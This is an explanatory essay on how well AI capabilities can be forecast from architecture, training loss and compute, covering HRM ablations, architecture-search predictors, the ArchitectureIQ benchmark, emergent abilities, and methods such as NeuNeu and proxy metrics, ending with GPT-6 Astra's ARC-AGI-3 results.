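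Architecture also affected what the models could do at a given loss. An ordinary transformer with 738 million parameters and an MLP-Mixer with 2.9 billion both reached a loss of 1.61. After fine-tuning, the transformer scored 78.3 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and the Mixer scored 58.9. The Mixer has no attention in the part of the network that reads the input. Tay and colleagues suggest that many SuperGLUE tasks require comparing two pieces of the input, which is difficult without attention. Because the two losses were equal, a forecast based on loss alone could not have predicted the difference in scores.

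They advised developers to be cautious about staking an expensive run on a design that drastically changes attention. This was reasonable in 2022, but such designs have since improved, and the failure of early versions turned out to be weak evidence about later ones. Three of every four attention layers in Kimi K3 keep only a fixed-size memory, and in the state-tracking experiments small recurrent networks handled far longer sequences than transformers did.

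### Taking apart the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 the Singapore company Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a brain-inspired network with 27 million parameters and no pre-training on text. HRM scored about 40 percent on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of Chollet's puzzle benchmark. The Poggio Lab at MIT compares this with 34.5 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 21.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7, which are far larger.

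HRM has two connected modules, a slow "planner" and a fast "worker". They run together briefly and produce a draft answer and a score for whether to stop. If the model continues, the draft goes through the modules again. Sapient credited the hierarchy of planner and worker for the results.

ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, tested this explanation in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). It first ran HRM on puzzles not available online. The model scored 32 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 percent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The researchers then changed one part of the system at a time and retrained it, a method called ablation.

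| Change | Result on the public puzzles |
|---|---|
| An ordinary transformer of the same size in place of the two modules | Within about 5 points of HRM, and equal to it when both made a single pass |
| One round of refinement instead of none | 13 points higher |
| Up to eight passes instead of one | About twice the score |
| Training on the 400 evaluation tasks alone, without 560 others | 31 percent instead of 41 |
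| 300 altered copies of each task instead of 1,000 | Almost no loss |

The transformer came this close to HRM without any tuning of its settings, and HRM used more computation, which may account for part of the remaining gap. The hierarchy therefore contributed little. Repeated refinement contributed much more, mainly during training. When tested with a single pass, a model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with only one.

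The fourth row of the table shows how much HRM's result depended on its training data. Each ARC task contains a few worked examples and a test question. HRM trained on the worked examples from the evaluation tasks, but not on the answers to the test questions. At test time, it received only the test question and an identification code for the puzzle. It had to learn what each code meant during training, so it could not attempt a puzzle missing from its training data. ARC Prize compares this with an earlier method by Liao and Gu that trains a network from scratch on the puzzle it has to solve. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), that method scored between 20 and 34 percent with only 76,000 parameters.

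Later work on a simplified successor, the Tiny Recursive Model, supports the same conclusion. The model replaces HRM's planner and worker with one network of 7 million parameters, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports a score of 45 percent, higher than HRM's. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, examined a public copy that scored 40 percent. This score came from a majority vote over 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, and a single attempt scored 29.25 percent. The model solved nothing when given the wrong identification codes. With the correct codes, it reached 38.25 percent after its first step of recursion, and the remaining steps added only about two points.

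Training and testing methods can also greatly affect results on other tasks. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) raised HRM's accuracy on very hard Sudoku puzzles from 54.5 to 96.9 percent by using more varied training data, altering the inputs, and pooling answers from several versions of the trained network.

*A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (2025) seems to contradict these findings. It concludes that architecture, rather than the amount of data or the order of training, is the main limit on how well standard transformers do on ARC tasks. But this conclusion covers only transformers without recurrence, whereas ARC Prize put its replacement transformer inside HRM's refinement loop, which made it recurrent. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) also interprets the later analyses of HRM as crediting recurrence rather than hierarchy. If the loop counts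 as part of the architecture, then architecture did matter, but not the part Sapient had emphasised. Although Sapient could describe its own design completely, it misjudged which part produced the score, and ARC Prize discovered this by retraining.

### Predictors for architecture search

In neural architecture search, a program looks for the best network in a large set of possible designs. The designs are usually small blocks that differ in their operations and the connections between them. Training every candidate would take too long, so researchers have built dozens of predictors to rank them in advance. They can check the rankings against public records of already trained networks. NAS-Bench-101, for example, covers 423,624 image classifiers, all trained on the same small images.

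The usual measure of success is a rank correlation such as Kendall's τ (tau), which is the share of network pairs that the predictor puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. A perfect ranking has a τ of 1, and a random one has a τ of about 0. If τ is 0.5, the predictor orders three out of four pairs correctly.

Some predictors learn from examples. *BlockQNN* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes each layer of a candidate design with five numbers, for its position, its type, its filter size and the one or two earlier layers that feed it. A small recurrent network processes the layers in order to produce a summary of the design, and a second network converts the summary into a predicted accuracy. To train the predictor, Zhong and colleagues sampled 2,000 random blocks, trained a network built from each, and adjusted the predictor until its outputs matched the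 measured accuracies. It could then rate a new design without training it. With the predictor, the search took 20 hours on one graphics processor instead of three days on 32. The best network it found had a slightly higher error rate on a standard image test, 3.15 percent instead of 2.80 percent.

A learned predictor takes only the architecture as input, but it is fitted to results from networks trained with the same recipe. Its prediction is therefore more like a forecast from trial runs than like a chip's peak speed calculated from its design.

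White, Zela and colleagues (2021) compared 31 predictors in *How Powerful are Performance Predictors in Neural Architecture Search?* On one popular set of candidate architectures, with enough processor time to train about 55 example networks, the best was a learned predictor with a τ of 0.73, meaning it ordered about 86 percent of pairs correctly. The learned predictors did significantly worse when all the candidates were close variants of a few good networks. This is a serious weakness for a developer who needs to choose between promising designs.

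Other predictors need no trained examples. Husistein, Reiher and Eckhoff (2024), in *NEAR*, compute a score from a network that still has its random starting weights. They reason that if two inputs produce nearly the same response inside a network, the network will have trouble telling them apart. To score a layer with 100 units, they feed in 100 sample inputs and record the responses in a table with one row per input and one column per unit. A standard calculation breaks the table down into 100 independent directions and gives the strength of each. If p<sub>k</sub> is the share of the total strength in direction k, the layer's effective rank is

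exp(−Σ p<sub>k</sub> ln p<sub>k</sub>).

If a layer has four units and its strength is divided equally among four directions, its effective rank is 4. If one direction has 70 percent of the strength and the others have 10 percent each, the effective rank is about 2.6. The NEAR score is the sum of the effective ranks of all the layers, measured before and after each layer's activation function, which is the nonlinear step applied to its output. A higher score predicts a better network. Larger layers can reach higher effective ranks, so the score partly reflects size.

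Parameter count is the baseline because anyone can calculate it from the design. The table compares it with NEAR and three other scores computed on untrained networks. Each figure is Kendall's τ between the score and the networks' accuracy after training on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories.

| Predictor | 15,625 networks with different operations | 32,768 networks with different layer sizes | NAS-Bench-101 |
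|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| NEAR | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| MeCo | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| SynFlow | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| Gradient norm | 0.48 | 0.53 | −0.17 |

On NAS-Bench-101, NEAR orders 76 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 65 percent for parameter count. On the networks with different layer sizes, the figures are 87 and about 85 percent. Husistein and colleagues tested eleven such scores on three menus, using three sets of pictures for two of them. Only NEAR and a score called ZiCo consistently beat parameter count on Spearman's ρ (rho), a second measure of rank correlation. Gradient norm, which measures how strongly a network's error responds to changes in its weights, ranked the networks in NAS-Bench-101 worse than chance.

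Broader comparisons are less favourable to these scores. In *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero*, Krishnakumar, White and colleagues (2022) tested 13 predictors, including simple counts, on 28 combinations of menu and task. Only a few predictors did well on most combinations, and one of the two most reliable was a count of the arithmetic operations in a pass through the network. All 13 did poorly on average on some tasks, such as working out the layout of a room from a picture. *Surprisingly Strong Performance Prediction with Neural Graph Features* (2024) found that some of the scores depend directly on the number of convolutions, a common image-processing operation, in the network. A predictor based on simple features of the wiring diagram was more accurate than the scores, though it had to learn from examples of trained networks. According to *RiPPLE* (2026), the best scores from untrained networks reach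 a Spearman correlation of only about 0.9.

Even that correlation would be a limited success for forecasting, because these predictors only rank architectures within one set, under one training recipe, and most of the tests involve small image classifiers. NEAR also does not use the correct answers, so it would give a network the same score whether the task was to sort pictures by the animal they show or by random labels, although the trained network would succeed at the first task and fail on new examples of the second. Husistein and colleagues note that NEAR measures how much a network can express and leaves out the training process. In their tests of different activation functions, it usually identified the worst one but could not reliably rank those that performed about equally well.

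### ArchitectureIQ

A forecaster with the full recipe should in principle be able to do better. *ArchitectureIQ* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models and human researchers can do so. Each of its 500 questions describes a dataset and three training recipes, in words and code, and asks which recipe will give the lowest error on new examples. The correct answer comes from running all three.

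The datasets are artificial, so nobody can remember results for them. They come from six families, including curves to fit, points to classify by which of two interleaved spirals they lie on, and sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. The networks are small and train for between 256 and 2,048 steps. In 170 questions the recipes differ only in architecture, in 168 only in the learning rule and its settings, and in 162 they can differ in both. Where the architectures differ, the largest has at most twice as many parameters as the smallest, so counting parameters helps little.

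Ten machine-learning researchers answered 50 of the 500 questions. They got 51 percent right on average, and the best got 66 percent. The leading language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, answered all 500 and got about 76 percent right.

Guessing would get a third of the questions right, so these percentages overstate what the participants knew. Ren and colleagues also asked four models questions with 2, 5 and 10 choices and found that their accuracy roughly followed

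accuracy = a + (1 − a) ÷ k,

where k is the number of choices and a is the share of questions to which the model knows the answer. It guesses on the rest. With three choices, a = (3 × accuracy − 1) ÷ 2, so an accuracy of 76 percent means that the model knew 64 percent of the answers. The last two columns of the table apply this formula to the scores.

| | Correct, all questions | Correct, learning rule only | Correct, architecture only | Known, all questions | Known, architecture only |
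|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76% | 87% | 58% | 65% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76% | 86% | 61% | 64% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 84% | 38% | 49% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 70% | 52% | 40% | 28% |
| Best researcher | 66% | 75% | 64% | 49% | 45% |
| Average researcher | 51% | – | – | 27% | – |

The formula treats knowledge as all or nothing. Someone who could always rule out one bad recipe, and then tossed a coin between the other two, would score 50 percent. The formula would credit them with knowing a quarter of the answers, although they were never certain of any. Its main use is to put scores on a scale where guessing counts as zero.

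On this scale, the leading models scored about 80 percent on questions about learning rules and about 40 percent on those about architecture. GPT-6 Astra's 38 percent on architecture is so close to the one-third expected from guessing that chance could easily explain it. GPT-4o, a much older model, did better on the architecture questions despite doing worse overall, so progress in language models has not reliably improved this skill.

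Ren and colleagues describe some models as worse than humans at judging architectures, but their evidence is thin. The best researcher answered only 22 architecture questions and got 14 right, so that accuracy is uncertain by about 20 percentage points in either direction. Choosing the best of ten people also tends to select someone who was lucky. If all ten had a true accuracy of 51 percent, the top score on 50 questions would average about 62 percent by chance.

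Giving the models more time to think changed their accuracy little, and they usually kept the same answer. That experiment used only 50 questions, so it could have missed an improvement of less than about 7 points. Ten solved examples did not reliably help either. Ren and colleagues conclude that the models rely on intuition, because the field has no theory that would let them work out an answer step by step, as they can in mathematics.

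### When only the data change

The best recipe sometimes depends on the dataset. In one case, one recipe won when the two spirals made three turns, and another won when they made a single turn. Ren and colleagues collected 52 pairs of questions like this, in which both questions had the same three recipes but different winners. Someone who ignored the dataset would choose the same recipe both times, so their accuracy could not exceed 50 percent.

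The four language models tested scored between 46 and 50 percent. They changed their answer in only 6 to 23 percent of the pairs. When the same recipe won on both datasets, their accuracy was between 81 and 95 percent. The models could reach the lower scores with a general sense of which recipes tend to work and no understanding of how the data matter, so it would be misleading to apply the formula to those scores and conclude that the models knew 19 to 25 percent of the answers.

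A second set of 25 pairs gave a similar result. GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, was the most accurate of 13 models at 52 percent. It got both questions right in three of the 25 pairs, about as many as random guessing would. Claude Opus 5 chose the same recipe for both questions in every pair.

Such reversals were rare, partly because the researchers required a clear winner on both datasets. In one of the six families, they sampled 13,169 pairs and found no reversals. Paying little attention to the data may therefore be reasonable when the datasets are similar, but it is a serious weakness when a developer wants to know whether a design that worked on one kind of data will work on another. Ren and colleagues call data the "dark matter" of AI, because people and language models understand it even less than they understand architectures.

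### What the questions leave out

Much of the models' success on ArchitectureIQ may come from one rule of thumb: pick the recipe that moves the weights farthest without becoming unstable. That recipe often wins because training is so short that many of the networks are still far from their best performance when it ends. Ren and colleagues wrote a set of rules based on this idea, and it answered 78.2 percent of the questions correctly, slightly more than the best language model. They developed the rules using questions from the same benchmark, so the comparison favours the rules. An ordinary statistical model that used 87 features of each question, and was trained on other questions of the same kind, reached 74.2 percent.

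This also helps explain why architecture was harder. When the recipes use different learning rules, a reader can often estimate from the step sizes alone which one will move the weights farthest. When all three share a learning rule, that clue is mostly gone. Ren and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 write down general principles as it answered practice questions, and tracked how often each one led to a correct answer. The principles they list about learning rules were right 74 to 90 percent of the time, compared with 63 to 65 percent for the two about architecture. One of those two was that a one-layer transformer will learn to predict simple symbol sequences faster than a four-layer one if training is very short. When GPT-4o received 20 of the principles along with each question, its accuracy on a sample of 50 questions rose from 53 to 68 percent.

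The questions are also easier than many real decisions. Ren and colleagues trained each recipe ten times from different random starting weights, and kept a question only if the winner's worst run beat every other recipe's best run. This gives each question a definite answer but excludes close comparisons, which are common when developers compare good designs.

The networks are also tiny. The widest network used for curves and spirals has 256 units per layer, and the largest transformer has four layers. A design that learns quickly over the first few hundred steps may not be the best after a long training run. Tay and colleagues found that architecture rankings can reverse as models grow, so even a perfect score on ArchitectureIQ would not show that someone could pick the better of two architectures for a large language model.

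## Studies of whether training loss predicts abilities

A developer who has forecast a planned model's loss still has to work out what a model with that loss will be able to do. The usual method first uses the amount of compute to predict either the loss or the probability the model will give to a benchmark's correct answers. It then converts that number into a benchmark score, using a curve fitted to smaller models. Meta forecast scores for its Llama 3 models this way, according to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025).

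Predicting abilities from training loss is less reliable than predicting the loss itself. Loss falls smoothly as compute grows by many orders of magnitude, but a task score can stay flat, jump or drop while the loss improves.

Models with the same loss can differ in ability, partly because loss is an average over all kinds of tokens. Suppose model A gives every correct token a probability of 0.5, while model B gives the easier half of the tokens a probability of almost 1 and the harder half a probability of 0.25. Both have a loss of 0.69, but B will be nearly perfect at a task that needs only the easier tokens and worse than A at one that needs the harder ones. Similarly, a transformer and an MLP-Mixer that Tay and colleagues trained to the same loss scored 19 points apart on SuperGLUE.

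### Ten tokens, all or nothing

The scoring rule can also hide steady progress. Suppose a question's only correct answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if all ten are right. A model with an 80 percent chance of getting each token right has a chance of 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11 percent, of getting the whole answer right.

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Chance of getting all ten right |
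|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% |

Raising the probability of each correct token from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the loss by 0.47 and raises the score by 11 points, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 cuts the loss by only 0.17 but raises the score by 49 points. Someone who saw only the scores might think the model had suddenly learned the task.

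In this example a forecaster could calculate the jump in advance, because the score is e<sup>−10 × loss</sup>. But the formula requires the loss on the answers themselves, and developers usually forecast the average loss on general text. The formula also assumes that only one answer counts as correct.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. By their definition, nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the smaller models' scores. On a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion. Wei and colleagues noted that better training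 data might lower these thresholds.

Results on the Word in Context test also show that people can misjudge the role of architecture. In this test, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when given one example. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame, and proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later succeeded without that change at 540 billion parameters, though not at 62 billion.

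Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring rules were partly responsible for sudden jumps in scores. On six tasks with such jumps, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved with model size even among smaller models whose scores were close to chance. They considered scoring rules an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on tasks where the model only chooses between given options. They also could not predict from the loss at what model size a jump would come.

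In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that most of the apparent jumps in ability came from the choice of metric. They wrote that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while linear or continuous metrics show smooth, predictable change (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025). When they plotted the same models' results with continuous metrics, most of the jumps disappeared. They accepted that some jumps might be real, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025).

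Later researchers did find jumps that remained when they changed the metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models during training, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. Accuracy and two continuous measures, including the probability of the correct answer, began to improve only after the training loss fell below a certain value. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists other tasks, such as modular arithmetic and converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, where scores jumped sharply even with partial credit. *Evidence of Phase Transitions* reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures of small models' output, such as word length.

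The choice of metric explains why many abilities seem to appear suddenly, but not all of them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still describes the suddenness as contested. For forecasting, whether anyone can predict where a jump will occur matters more. A loss threshold would help, because developers can predict when a model's loss will reach a given value. But researchers have found these thresholds by studying models that had already crossed them, so the method can't be used for an ability that no model yet has.

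### How multiple-choice scoring loses information

A year after the metrics paper, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) showed in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that a continuous metric is not always enough to make performance predictable. They tested five model families, with up to 13 billion parameters, on popular multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the correct answer's score tracked compute at each stage of scoring.

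1. The model gives the correct answer a probability, out of everything it could write next. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles, this probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90 percent of the questions.
2. The scorer ignores everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 drops to about 40 percent.
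3. The option with the highest probability becomes the model's answer, which is either right or wrong. This weakens the correlation further.

Predictability falls most in the second stage, because the result there depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 will answer correctly if the other 0.6 is spread evenly over three wrong options, but incorrectly if 0.5 of it goes to one of them. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting the probability of each wrong option too.

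A model can get worse at a question while its loss on the correct answer improves. For example, if the correct option's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and a wrong option's rises from 0.05 to 0.35, the model switches from the right answer to the wrong one. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options usually rise together as compute grows, but that for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones could vary by orders of magnitude.

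They tried the Brier score, a continuous measure of how far a set of probabilities is from the truth, but it did not restore the lost correlation. Testing on more questions doesn't solve the problem either, because shifts in probability between wrong options do not cancel out in the average. They suggest fitting a separate trend to every option of every question, but do not know whether such trends could be extrapolated.

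### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

Writing a program is a different kind of task, because there are no listed options to choose from. Besides GPT-4's loss, OpenAI forecast its results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that a computer checks by running the code. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives the formula

−(average of log pass rate) = αC<sup>−k</sup>,

where a problem's pass rate is the share of the model's attempts that succeed, C is compute, and α (alpha) and k are constants fitted to smaller models. None of those models had used more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI recorded its predictions before training finished.

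OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. OpenAI says its predictions for the other groups were almost as good, the main exception being the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. It gives no error figures.

This was a success for trial runs, but only over a restricted range of problems. A pass rate of zero has no logarithm, and very low pass rates are hard to measure, so OpenAI could only use problems that its small models sometimes solved. It therefore made no forecast for the hardest problems, where a large model would be most likely to show a new ability. Averaging logarithms also gives a different result from averaging scores. Pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1 on two problems have the same average logarithm as 0.3 and 0.3, but their ordinary average is 0.5 rather than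 0.3.

OpenAI also concluded that some capabilities remain hard to predict. Its example is Hindsight Neglect, a task in which a model has to judge whether a bet was a good one, regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones were less accurate than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed this trend.

### Forty-six tasks and six kinds of curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, asked how common such exceptions are. They used results that another group, Gadre and colleagues, had published for many language models on 46 tasks. Gadre and colleagues had reported that scores often follow a curve of the form

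score = a × e<sup>c × loss</sup> + b.

Plotting the score against e<sup>c × loss</sup> turns the relationship between loss and score into a straight line, which is easy to extend to larger models. Lourie and colleagues sorted the tasks by the shape of their curves.

| Shape | What happens to the score as the loss falls |
|---|---|
| Predictable | It improves along the simple curve |
| Inverse | It gets worse |
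| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction along the way |
| Noisy | It improves, but with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | It shows no clear pattern |
| Breakthrough | It stays flat, then rises steeply and levels off |

Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 percent, were predictable. The other 28 fell into the remaining five groups, and many came from well-known benchmarks.

The 39 percent measures how often the curve closely fits existing models, not how often a forecast for a larger model would succeed. A task that fits the curve well could still depart from it later, and a task that looks like it has no trend among small models may follow one among larger models. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one collection of models because their losses were too similar, but it did show a trend in a collection with a wider range of losses.

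Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of text for measuring loss could reverse a comparison between models. They compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a more mixed collection. Comparing the losses of models trained on different data requires a common test text, and there is no obvious choice.

| Task | Loss measured on C4 | Loss measured on computer code |
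|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | The two sets follow the same curve | C4 models appear much better at the same loss |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | RedPajama models appear better at the same loss | C4 models appear better at the same loss |

The models and their answers were the same in both columns, so a forecaster who wants to know which training data will lead to better scores could draw opposite conclusions from the same experiment.

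Even with the same training data and test text, other details of the experiment affected the results. Lourie and colleagues compared two research groups' results on the same tasks. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, one group's scores changed direction as loss fell, while the other's followed a clean curve. The groups had used somewhat different architectures and prompts, and one had removed some of the answer options. Lourie and colleagues conclude that researchers should check that a scaling law holds in their own setting before relying on it. They acknowledge that better techniques may make these forecasts routine, as happened with training neural networks, which was once unreliable.

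### More regular results under one recipe

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, got much more regular results by holding the recipe fixed. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on the same mixture of web text, code and mathematics, always using 20 tokens per parameter in the main experiment. They then skipped the loss and predicted accuracy directly from compute:

−log Q = A ÷ C<sup>α</sup>.

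Q is accuracy, and A and α are fitted separately for each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, accuracy is first rescaled so that random guessing scores zero.

Suppose each tenfold increase in compute halves the left-hand side of the formula. A model with 6 percent accuracy would then reach 25, 50, 71, 84 and 92 percent over the next five increases. Accuracy therefore rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off, without any sudden change in the model. The ten-token answer would follow the formula exactly if the loss per token fell towards zero as a power law.

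To test the formula, Krajewski and colleagues fitted it to smaller models and predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The errors on twelve benchmarks averaged 2.0 percentage points and ranged from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in the first step that grow in the second.

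These results are compatible with those of Lourie and colleagues, who combined models trained on different data and tested many more tasks. Krajewski and colleagues tested twelve tasks, none of which was among the three whose curves Lourie and colleagues identified as changing shape between research groups. Krajewski and colleagues also left out runs that scored within five points of guessing, because these were too erratic, and found that each benchmark needs a minimum amount of compute before its curve becomes reliable.

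The constants also depend on the data. Models trained only on C4 followed similar curves on eight tasks, but were no better than chance at code and mathematics. The architecture and compute were the same as before, so a forecaster could not have predicted this from them. Krajewski and colleagues did not test other architectures or learning rules, and expect that α may change with the training recipe.

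### Newer forecasting methods

Two methods from 2026 use more information than the average loss. For one of them, described in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to predict how other networks' scores would develop. They trained it on data from 144 public training runs, which used 24 datasets and models with between 90 million and 1 billion parameters. NeuNeu predicts the scores for the rest of a new run from the scores in its first 20 percent and the probabilities that the model gives to each of 256,000 words of text.

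NeuNeu's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 points. For comparison, Hu and colleagues fitted an S-shaped logistic curve from loss to score for each task, and these curves had an average error of 3.56 points. They gave the curves the true loss at every later stage of the run, so none of that error came from forecasting the loss.

The logistic curves did worst on unfamiliar kinds of model. Their error on Pythia and on OLMo-Hybrid, which mixes attention with recurrent layers, was about four times their error on new runs of the models used for fitting. These models differ in data and size as well as architecture, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of architecture. It does show that a curve that predicts scores from loss may not work for a new kind of system. NeuNeu was trained only on transformers but still predicted OLMo-Hybrid's scores well.

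Most of NeuNeu's advantage over the logistic curves came from following the task scores. A version given no information about loss achieved about 90 percent of the improvement. Adding the average loss did not help, but adding the individual token probabilities provided the other 10 percent.

Many of the scores hardly vary, so an average error of two points is less impressive than it sounds. On MMLU, a forecaster who always predicted the average score in the training data would be off by 3.9 points. The logistic curve was off by 3.6 and NeuNeu by 2.0. Hu and colleagues also used NeuNeu to predict which of two training runs would finish with the higher score. It was right 77 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the logistic curves and 50 percent for a coin toss.

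*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) replaces the loss on general text with measurements on worked solutions. The researchers show a model a solution written by an expert, either a person or a stronger model, and record its predictions for each next token. One of their 80 measures is how often the expert's token is among the model's five most likely choices. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still predict the expert's tokens well, so these measures can show progress while its score is still at chance.

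The new method was tested on one model with 7 billion parameters. It used the first 80,000 training steps to predict the model's scores on ten benchmarks after 1.4 million steps. Its average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute, but it was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks. It missed by 0.3 points on HellaSwag, where the loss forecast missed by 9.4. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, it missed by 6.9 points, while the compute forecast was almost exact.

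| Method | What the forecaster needs | How far ahead it predicts | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy directly from compute (Krajewski and colleagues) | Smaller models trained by the same recipe | Up to 6.7 times the compute | 1.5 to 2.0 |
| Two-step forecast (same models) | Smaller models trained by the same recipe | Up to 6.7 times the compute | 4.4 to 4.7 |
| NeuNeu (Hu and colleagues) | The first 20 percent of the run | To the end of the run | 2.0 |
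| Logistic curve from loss (same runs) | Other runs, and the true later loss | To the end of the run | 3.6 |
| Expert solutions (Patel and colleagues) | The first 6 percent of the run | 18 times the compute | 2.4 |
| Loss on web text (same run) | The first 6 percent of the run | 18 times the compute | 5.9 |

The groups used different models and tasks, so the errors are comparable only within each pair of rows. Both 2026 methods forecast the scores of a model whose training has already begun, so they can help a developer decide whether to continue an expensive run, but not whether to build an untried design.

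Patel and colleagues did find smaller models useful for choosing training data. Using models as small as 4 million parameters, they predicted which of two datasets would give 1-billion-parameter models higher scores, and they were right for more than 85 percent of the pairs among 25 datasets. This took about a hundred-thousandth of the larger models' compute. But the benchmarks were fairly easy multiple-choice tests. The researchers have not yet forecast scores on hard reasoning problems from early training, where their method would be most valuable.

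### Different scores from the same architecture

All these forecasts concern models as they are after pre-training, but developers change them considerably before release. In 2023, post-training seemed to matter little for test scores. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after the reinforcement learning that made it a better assistant. Since then, developers have used post-training to teach models to reason, and loss on general text now predicts the resulting models' performance poorly. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on web text and found an average correlation of only 0.36 with the models' rankings on six hard benchmarks. Measures based on expert solutions reached 0.81, after the researchers had tuned them on other benchmarks.

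Letting a model write out intermediate steps can change the size at which an ability appears. GPT-3 needed 13 billion parameters before it could do three-digit addition with any success. Wei and colleagues cite an experiment in which writing out the steps began to help with eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters, less than 1/300 the size. The smaller models had received special training for this, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

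A forecast of success at programming must also specify how many attempts the model gets. A programmer who can test ten candidate programs and keep one that works needs a less reliable model than someone who can use only the first. Krajewski and colleagues found that the benefit of additional attempts follows a regular curve and is larger for models trained with more compute.

A clear example is the results of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's benchmark. The benchmark consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal, and scores higher for using fewer actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 percent with one set-up and 99.9 percent with another.

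In the Standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, Astra can carry information forward only by writing notes. The Provider Adapter set-up uses OpenAI's own memory tools, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize ran both set-ups with different limits on how much the model could think.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
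|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At maximum effort, changing only the set-up raised the score by 36 points and cut the cost of the test from $26,000 to about $17,000. Astra's loss on any given text does not depend on the set-up, so no formula that uses only the loss could predict both scores. Nor could a formula that uses only the architecture, or even the full recipe.

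More reasoning raised the score considerably in the Standard set-up, although Astra did better there with no reasoning than with a little. With the Provider Adapter, more reasoning made little difference. A forecaster who had measured the effect of reasoning in one set-up could not have used that measurement to predict its effect in the other.

In a third set-up, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. The model built its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs to find a route, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize regards such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or notepad.

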